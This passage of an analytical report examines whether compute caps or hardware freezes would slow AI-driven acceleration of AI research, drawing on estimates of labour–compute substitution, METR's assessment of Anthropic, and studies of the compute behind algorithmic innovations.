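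A sceptic can answer that researchers learn little about the next leading model from experiments on small or outdated ones. They may need tests that use, for example, 1% as much compute as the largest training run. Better algorithms don't let researchers run more of these tests, because each test still takes 1% of the largest run's compute, however capable the resulting model is.

Davidson replies that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. Davidson also notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI compute. The world could therefore run fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs than ten years earlier, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the number of such experiments determines how fast algorithms improve. The evidence is weaker if researchers got better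 at extrapolating in the meantime, but in that case they could presumably get better still.

Whitfill and Wu tested both versions on data from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company should use more compute per researcher, and the size of that shift gives σ.

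| Version | What researchers combine with labour | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | experiment compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | substitutes |
| Frontier experiments | experiment compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs | −0.10 | 0.18 | complements |

The second estimate of σ is negative, which is impossible in theory, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows.

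The same budgets support opposite conclusions because, relative to wages, the price of an operation fell sharply while the price of an experiment rose. Companies normally spend a smaller share of their budget on a complement when its price falls, but these companies spent a larger share on compute, as if it were replacing staff. The largest training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, however, so an experiment at 1% of that size became more expensive. Companies spend a larger share on something whose price has risen when they can't easily manage with less of it, and these companies did spend a larger share on experiments.

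Whitfill and Wu note one reason to prefer the frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The baseline is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu use another method, σ drops from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the result qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 implies that compute and researchers are complements, while a σ above 1 implies that they are substitutes.

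The frontier version has a serious weakness of its own, because the companies don't publish their experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure is also doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, with experiments and unreleased models taking the rest. A wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

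The evidence leans slightly towards researchers and experiment compute being complements, but it is too weak to settle much. Chan and colleagues call it mixed. They think an explosion on fixed hardware is probably impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether they have to.

Taken literally, the frontier version also implies that cutting a company's chips doesn't slow its algorithmic progress, as long as it still has plenty of AI researchers. Suppose that a cap removes nine tenths of the company's chips, and that the company shrinks its largest training runs tenfold to match. Experiments at 1% of that size shrink tenfold too, so the company can run as many of them as before, and its algorithms keep improving at the same pace. Its new AI models are worse, because it trains them with a tenth of the compute. Under the frontier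 version, then, freezing hardware prevents an explosion, and cutting hardware further sets AI back by a fixed amount without slowing later progress. This may be too simple, since a company confined to small runs could miss algorithms that help only in large ones.

### Measuring the loop without a formula

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right production function. It depends on how much intelligence helps with research and on how AI systems differ from people, and both are poorly understood. They suggest instead measuring how much research output rises as AI improves. If experiment compute limits research, each improvement in AI should add less output than the one before.

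They measure AI capabilities with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that progress can accelerate without more chips or staff if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, and they see signs that the figure is rising. The 9% could be too high for research, because an engineer who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

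The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam illustrates this with Cunningham and colleagues' model, but that model's central figures imply a much smaller gap, since 15% is less than twice 9%. Naam expects AI to keep improving extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but thinks that keeping up the pace will take exponentially more resources. If that is right, a hardware freeze would slow progress well before an explosion became a concern.

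Both estimates describe AI that still needs people for much of the research, so neither can show how much a company would gain from AI researchers that need no help, or how soon a lack of experiments would limit those researchers.

### Limits on working in parallel

Even with unlimited chips, a company may not be able to use unlimited researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from a difference between goods and ideas: a second identical factory doubles output, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of ideas. More researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

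The growth equation allows for some duplication through λ but puts no limit on how much parallel research can speed up progress. Trammell argues that a limit must exist at any given time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

AI research has the same problem in two forms. Some steps in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't make any one of them finish sooner. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work. Ord makes a closely related argument about the minimum length of each round of self-improvement. Both authors think time can remain scarce when labour is abundant.

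Trammell calls the methods that let researchers work side by side, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents, "parallelization technology". The amount of useful research at any moment depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and chips or the methods for using them together. If these methods improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual explosion follows. If they improve more slowly, the explosion takes longer, and if they improve slowly enough, automation raises the growth rate of AI without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

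AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. They can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-off jump when they take over research, but doesn't expect the limit to disappear. Identical researchers also tend to have the same blind spots, at least with current models.

Researchers have begun to measure how well agents work together. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes Ord's analysis of agent "swarms" in *Import AI 475* (Clark 2026). Using ten times as many agents achieves about as much as letting one agent use three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. Ord had hoped for a lower value and thinks swarms may make an explosion more likely. However, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam 2026), Naam doubts that large numbers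 of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

A compute cap slows research only if it removes chips that the company could have put to good use. Limits on parallel work therefore make a cap less effective, while limits on compute make it more effective, though people often cite both as reasons to doubt an explosion. Chan and colleagues' central estimate was that OpenAI's chips could supply 20 million researcher-days of work per day. If the company could coordinate only one million AI researchers, a tenfold cut would still leave it with twice as many as it could use. The company could also have more experiment compute than it can use if researchers spend most of their time waiting for results and have few other ideas worth testing.

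Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Someone could run the same test with a fixed group of agents and less and less compute, which would measure a cap's effect much more directly. The companies could learn more from their own records. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) argues for publishing their data, and Cunningham and colleagues ask for a breakdown of research spending into staff, experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers. They found no public figures for the last category.

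## What AI companies' recent acceleration shows about labour and compute

Companies where AI already does much of the research offer a partial test of these models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, was the first close look at such a company by outsiders. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

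### Anthropic's progress since October 2025

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR, which relied on this index, judges the overall speed-up to be "around twice", though it thinks the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3.

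The estimate depends heavily on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, which may partly explain why public benchmarks showed no clear speed-up in August. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are close to the top score on more and more of them.

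METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, which had been a serious rival explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd thought an unusually large training run or chance explained the jump in Anthropic's Mythos model better than AI help did.

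Outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redacted material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI. It also includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which anyone designing a compute cap would most want to see.

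### Why productivity gains shrink on the way to progress

Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, a far bigger gain than a doubling of progress. Part of the gap comes from what people mean by "productive". In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt separates several meanings. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Another, which Greenblatt calls serial labour acceleration, is how many times faster everyone would have to think, write and hold meetings without AI to be as useful as they are with it. The first number can be much higher because people use AI for jobs they would never have bothered to do by hand.

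Self-reports are also unreliable. Kwa, a METR researcher, recalls a trial in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had in fact made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

The speed-up from AI can be measured directly on a small scale. In the pilot study behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using an AI model that METR assigned at random. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This result comes from a single task with a clear score. It also compares one generation of models with another,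 so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI.

Kwa's own estimate, from July 2026, starts with output. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, perhaps half of it by time, and an eightfold increase in half of the work raises a researcher's total output by 8^0.5, or 2.8-fold. Under the Cobb-Douglas rule, with Greenblatt's rough exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, 2.8 times the labour with no extra compute makes algorithms improve only 1.8 times as fast. Finally, Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which AI help doesn't directly speed up. Applying those weights to Kwa's figure completes the chain:

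| Quantity | Calculation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | Anthropic's count | 8-fold |
| Output per researcher | 8^0.5 | 2.8-fold |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 2.83^0.55 | 1.8-fold |
| Pace of AI progress overall | ⅔ × 1.77 + ⅓ | 1.5-fold |

Kwa finds that the result in the second row hardly depends on whether extra code can replace other research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers move their time to other tasks, and they could have produced eight times the code only if AI made coding more than 20 times as fast. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of their day coding, and a fivefold speed-up is enough to produce that much code. Output per researcher comes out between 2.7 and 3 in both cases.

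Code quality is a bigger worry, because AI may write more lines for the same job and some of the new code is barely useful. If AI code takes 1.8 times as many lines, the estimate of output per researcher falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though other METR staff disagree with the analysis.

Cotra does a similar calculation, working backwards from METR's result. For AI progress to double while training compute grows as before, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the required gain in labour is the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace for a year would take an even larger gain in labour, which Cotra estimates at roughly tenfold.

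The tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report, but four times Kwa's estimate for the spring. AI help may have grown that much by October, since the models improved. But Cotra's calculation also assumes that experiment compute kept growing as it had before.

### Tadepalli's reanalysis

On 28 November 2026 Tadepalli questioned that assumption. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each chip available for experiments becomes more valuable and the company has a strong reason to buy more of them. The reanalysis then takes four steps:

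1. Software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, as in Greenblatt's formula.
2. AI makes researchers K times as productive, and the company responds by increasing research compute K-fold.
3. Progress therefore speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. Measured in doublings, labour contributes 55% of the speed-up and compute 45%, whatever the size of K.
4. METR's 80% covers the two together. AI labour gets 55% of it, which is 44% of the whole acceleration, and extra research compute gets 36%. Other causes account for the remaining 20%.

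This would also explain how progress could double without a tenfold gain in labour. If researchers became 2.8 times as productive and research compute rose to 2.8 times its earlier trend, algorithms would improve 2.8 times as fast and overall AI progress would be about 2.2 times as fast, slightly above METR's estimate.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't contradict Tadepalli, because a company can run far more experiments without growing its training runs any faster. Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli's reanalysis. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as being "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

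The exact split is sensitive to the choice of exponents. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. AI's share would be 56% in the first case and 24% in the second, so it may not be under half, but compute's contribution is substantial in both.

A company might also have increased compute by less than K, because chips become more expensive as it tries to get more. Todd noted that the price of renting compute rose 30% in four months in early 2026, after years of decline. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts this point but calculates that labour would account for 80% of the joint effect only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Anthropic's increase would then have been less than a third of what Tadepalli's basic model predicts.

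Nobody outside Anthropic can check what it did. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But spending was also growing quickly before October 2025, and steady growth can't explain an acceleration. Tadepalli's account requires *research* compute to have grown faster than before, either because total compute did or because research got a larger share. Anthropic has proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate compute, and publishing these figures regularly would help settle whether growth in research compute sped up.

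### What the split means for a cap

If the pace of AI progress at Anthropic did double, Tadepalli's proportions imply that AI labour sped progress up 1.36-fold, extra research compute 1.28-fold and other causes 1.15-fold. A cap that kept research compute on its earlier growth path would then have limited the acceleration to about 1.6-fold. If AI labour had instead caused all of the speed-up that METR credits to AI, the same cap would not have reduced the acceleration.

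METR could reasonably reply that AI deserves credit for the extra compute too, since the chips were worth buying only because AI had supplied so many ideas to test. But the credit doesn't matter to a regulator, because the part of the acceleration that comes from compute still requires chips, which a cap can restrict.

A freeze would slow research more, because it would also end the ordinary growth in compute. Kwa gives an example in which researchers become 3.5 times as productive over two years while compute grows eightfold, and research ends up going 5.1 times as fast. With compute frozen, the same researchers would work only twice as fast as before AI help. Tadepalli concludes that the reanalysis favours rules restricting research compute, which seems right as long as the aim is to slow AI progress.

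The split also affects a commitment Anthropic has made. Its safety policy defines a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. Capabilities must progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. The case for that is weaker if more than a third of the acceleration came from compute.

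### Google DeepMind's faster releases

Google DeepMind also credits AI with part of its recent progress. In an interview published on 29 November 2026, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities and said it had contributed to a faster release schedule (described in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Here the term covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI doing research alone.

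An interview about a run of product launches is weaker evidence than METR's measurements at Anthropic, and releasing models more often isn't the same as improving them faster. Crediting AI in general terms also doesn't show how much AI helped and how much extra chips did. Outsiders would need to know how fast Google DeepMind's research compute grew over the same period to tell the two apart.

### Why growing companies can't test a cap

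No company has yet run AI researchers on a fixed compute budget. At Anthropic, the quality of AI help and the supply of compute rose together, so separating their effects requires a formula like Greenblatt's, which is part of the dispute.

The changes so far are also too small to show which formula is right. With equal weights and today's experiment compute, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress about 1.7 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 1.6 times as fast if it is −0.4. METR's confidence interval is far too wide to distinguish these two results. With a thousand times the labour, progress would be 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only 5 times as fast if it is −0.4. Greenblatt trusts the 0.55 and 0.45 exponents only for increases below about 30-fold.

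Companies with a growing supply of chips also have little reason to economise on experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Under a cap, the same people, or the AI systems that replace them, would presumably choose the two or three most promising ideas and test them on smaller models. We can't tell from today's records how much progress they would lose.

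## Which algorithmic advances could be found with little compute

Past discoveries offer another way to judge a cap, because researchers usually publish enough detail to show roughly how much compute went into developing today's algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) used those details to work out which discoveries a cap would have prevented, and found that even very strict caps would have prevented only about half. This is probably the best direct evidence that caps would do little to slow algorithmic progress, though its strength depends heavily on how important the prevented discoveries were.

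### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett started with two open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because their developers had described their training in detail. These models and three predecessors use 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total number of operations used to train all the models in the original paper. For the 23 innovations whose papers gave enough detail about the researchers' chips, Barnett also worked out the chips' combined capacity.

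Nine innovations, a quarter of the total, took a negligible number of operations. Nearly all of these are more efficient ways to perform the same calculation as before. The researchers knew the result would be identical, so they did not need to train a whole model to check it.

About half of the innovations would have been allowed under a cap at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 (around 10²¹ FLOP), or under a cap of eight H100s. Both caps are extremely strict. Grok 4 took about 500,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, and OpenAI has chips equivalent to roughly 200,000 times the eight-H100 cap. A government could hardly enforce a stricter cap, because there is no known way to find every cluster of eight H100s in the world (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). Scher concludes that chip controls would need restrictions on research alongside them.

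The two caps catch different things, as three of Barnett's entries show:

| Innovation | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) | Within 10²¹ FLOP? | Within eight H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 | yes | yes |
| ZeRO | negligible | 50 | yes | no |
| Removing repeated lines from web text | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 2 | no | yes |

The inventors of the transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of a single H100. Neither cap would have constrained them. ZeRO splits what a training run keeps in memory across many chips, instead of storing a full copy on each. Testing it took only a few training steps but required many chips. The researchers who removed repeated lines needed much more training but few chips, so they could use a small machine and let it run. Eight H100s running for a year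 at 40% of their peak speed perform about 10²³ operations, a hundred times the GPT-2 cap.

The hardware cap would have blocked nine of the 23 innovations whose hardware is known. Eight of those nine are techniques for training large models across many chips, so the cap would have blocked very little research that is useful to people limited to eight chips.

### An average over ten years

Excluding innovations that took negligible compute, the operations used per algorithmic innovation rose 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity rose 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). The capacity that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress,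 although they would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train leading models in 2025.

Because of this growth, the overall figure of one half hides a large change. Sorting Barnett's entries by date gives:

| Year of publication | Innovations | Within 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 12 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 6 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

The 2024 innovations took between 2.8 × 10²¹ and 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. None of them has a hardware estimate, so the result for eight H100s applies only to research up to 2023.

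This doesn't prove that the easy discoveries have run out. Barnett finds that researchers with more chips run bigger experiments, and they do so whether or not they need to. Most of the 2024 papers come from companies, which had enough compute to confirm an idea on a large model before publishing it. A team with less compute might have found the same idea and left that test to someone else. Still, anyone who expects a GPT-2 cap to allow half of *future* innovations is relying mostly on papers from before 2022.

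If all 36 innovations had contributed equally and their gains multiplied, a cap that blocked half of them would have halved the pace of progress, measured in doublings. Barnett's view that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress "dramatically" is fair if the comparison is with stopping it, but halving the pace still counts as slowing the loop under the definitions used here.

### Failed experiments and thrift

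Papers usually leave out failed attempts and early exploration, which may have taken far more compute than the successful experiments they describe. Barnett therefore calls the estimates a lower bound on the compute that researchers used. The estimates also exclude the earlier work that each innovation built on, later tests at larger scale, and unpublished work at closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

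The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, gives some idea of the size of the gap. People compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s, which is also Barnett's hardware cap. The record started at 45 minutes and had fallen to 96.8 seconds before the AI system in *Aster* (2026) cut another 1.6 seconds. An early advance called Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training, cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, according to the list of records in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025). The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, later used Muon to train it. People can therefore find a useful idea on eight chips that carries over to far larger runs.

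But searching for such ideas can take a lot of compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, using about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of H200 time (the H200 is an H100 with more memory). Counting only the winning run would leave out nearly all of that compute. With eight chips, the search would have taken about ten weeks. Even at 40% of peak speed, it used about 2 × 10²² operations, 20 times the GPT-2 cap, to reduce the number of steps by 2%.

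But these agents were using idle chips and had little reason to save compute. Nor did most of the researchers in Barnett's sample, who worked when compute was fairly plentiful. Under a cap they would have used less, so the published figures are not a lower bound on the compute that the discoveries required. More capable researchers might need even less. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 AI models, the best model got down to 2,726 steps.

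DeepSeek is the usual example of efficient AI development with limited compute, because US export controls had restricted its access to chips. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, note that the company trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100s for a version of Llama 3.1 that was no better. But Barnett estimates that two of the methods that made DeepSeek-V3 efficient, its own mixture-of-experts and attention designs, each took more than 10²³ FLOP to develop. Although DeepSeek had less compute than Meta, it had far more than either of Barnett's caps would have allowed.

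It is harder to judge how much the lack of large-scale tests matters, because that depends on what the cap covers. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". This is a serious problem for a company that is allowed only small experiments but still plans a huge training run. If the cap also applies to training runs, the company needs only ideas that work at the size it is allowed, and it can test those directly.

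### Advances that pay off only at scale

Barnett's count gives every innovation the same weight, so the transformer counts as much as a better way of splitting words into pieces. Sanderson and colleagues instead ask how much compute each advance saves, and whether the saving depends on the size of the training run. They call an advance *compute-independent* if it saves about the same proportion of compute at any size. An advance is *compute-dependent* if it helps little or even hurts in small runs but saves a lot of compute in large ones. This is the same idea as a scale-dependent innovation.

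The classification depends on how much compute an advance needs to be useful. Researchers may well discover a compute-dependent advance in small experiments, as the transformer's inventors did, so the classification is compatible with Barnett's result.

From published results, Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the model for each word, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11. Both advances are compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances saved much less. Rotary position embeddings, which tell the model each word's position, cut compute by a factor of 1.7, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, cut it by about the same. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary by team member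 Josephson (2025), attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain to compute-dependent advances.

The team's experiments support this only weakly. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two compute-dependent methods, multi-query attention and sparse attention, made the smaller model less efficient than the baseline and the larger one almost as efficient, so neither size showed a benefit. Three supposedly compute-independent methods together made the smaller model 3.5 times as efficient, but the larger one only 1.8 times. Either the categories are less distinct than their names suggest, or we can't learn much from models this small.

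Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues provide better evidence in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They first changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the algorithmic changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7.

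They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The transformers improved faster as compute grew, so their advantage kept widening. By the fitted curves, it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Extending the curves to a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives these savings relative to an LSTM:

| Change | Saving at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
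| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total is only about 20-fold. The gains from the first two changes depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the progress at 2023 compute, counted in doublings.

Researchers found the transformer with very little compute, 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Finding the better balance, known as the Chinchilla scaling laws, took far more, about 10²³ FLOP by Barnett's estimate. These laws corrected an earlier rule that was wrong partly because it was based on small models. Under a cap at GPT-2's compute, researchers could still have made that mistake, but correcting it would have been much harder.

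#### Why finding the idea may not be enough

Suppose researchers at a company under a cap discover an algorithm that cuts compute threefold in a run of 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that its advantage doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. It would cut compute 24-fold in a run of 10²¹ FLOP, the most the cap allows, and 768-fold in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap doesn't prevent the discovery, but the company misses out on 97% of the larger saving, or a little over half measured in doublings. Its models fall behind both because they are trained with less compute and because the algorithm saves less at that scale.

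Some ideas would also be easy to miss. A method that slightly worsens results in every experiment a researcher has the compute to run looks like a failure, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that good algorithms may have gone unnoticed for this reason. Davidson expects researchers to extrapolate from ever smaller tests. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at the leading companies now run on dozens or hundreds of H100s. Those may well be large enough to reveal a scale-dependent advance, but experiments on eight H100s may not be.

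Barnett left out post-training methods, which could be an even clearer case of scale dependence. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Epoch AI thinks such training would plausibly have been wasted on GPT-2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also treats it as probably scale-dependent, but says nobody has measured this properly.

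Unlike a low cap, a hardware freeze at today's level would let companies keep the full advantage of the transformer at the scale they have already reached, but that advantage would stop growing. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from a few old algorithms whose benefits grew each year with compute, rather than from a steady supply of new ones. The scale-independent changes they identify amount to a 2.6-fold gain over 11 years, or about 9% a year, which is slow enough for the software loop to fizzle in Tadepalli's calibration.

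Forethought concludes that a firm limit on the size of training runs would work better than people had assumed, but warns that the benefit may not outlast the limit. The longer a scale-dependent idea goes undiscovered while compute grows, the more obvious it becomes. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale. If a government kept runs small for five years and then lifted the limit, companies would probably find many of the missing ideas quickly.

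#### How far to trust the scaling evidence

The 3,360-fold figure is extrapolated from tiny models with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that the experiments stopped several orders of magnitude short of the scales that matter. Changing the gap between the two fitted slopes by 25% can move the total as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold, even when the curves are made to match the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The general conclusion that scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress is more robust than the figure itself, because it holds across that whole range.

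A larger gap is that these studies mostly leave out data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on it, and only four of Barnett's 36 innovations concern data or how to split text into pieces. For *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained small models on every combination of the public training recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundredth of the GPT-2 cap, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7, so these gains were available even to someone with very little compute.

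This is the best reason to doubt that a low cap would withhold most of the benefit. Ryan Greenblatt adds that automated researchers could seemingly find many of the past improvements in data by trial and error, training small models on different datasets and keeping whatever works. But most of the datasets in the test were selections from the same crawl of the web, and the gains from filtering a fixed stock of text eventually run out. The gains may also shrink in larger models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text without much harm. Careful data selection would then be most valuable to the people whom a cap limits to small models.

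## How far algorithms could improve before reaching their limits

If a compute cap never changes, the best AI a company can ever build depends on how much further its algorithms can improve. If only a tenfold gain is left, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP can never produce a better AI than 10²⁷ FLOP would with today's methods, however clever the company's AI researchers become. But if a trillionfold gain is left, the same cap may slow progress but barely limits how capable the AI eventually becomes.

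Some limit must exist, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top expert. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden call the point beyond which software efficiency can't improve its *effective limit*. To estimate how far away that limit is, they compare the training of the first AI that can take over AI research with human learning, then ask how far human learning falls short of the ideal.

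### The distance in orders of magnitude

The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person uses roughly 10²⁴ FLOP to become an expert. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to take over research will need 10²⁸ FLOP of training, and that each operation it performs afterwards will be as useful for research as one in a human brain. On those assumptions, the AI learns 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) less efficiently than a person. Because the compute figures for both the brain and the AI are uncertain, Davidson and Houlden use a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

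People aren't ideal learners either. Davidson and Houlden list several ways to improve on them:

| Source of gain over human learning | Factor |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 |
| More of the learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Fewer biological constraints, the learning ability of the most gifted people, and better communication than language allows (all three together) | about 30 to 10,000 |

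Together, these gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10, because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they equate this total with 6 to 16 years of AI progress at that pace.

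The largest factor comes from the Chinchilla scaling laws, which imply that a language model learns most efficiently from about 20 tokens per parameter. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain has about 10¹⁴ parameters, but at one piece of data per second it takes in only about 10⁹ pieces in 30 years. A smaller network trained on far more data should therefore perform equally well with less compute. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated that this would reduce the compute needed by 4.5 orders of magnitude, or about 30,000-fold.

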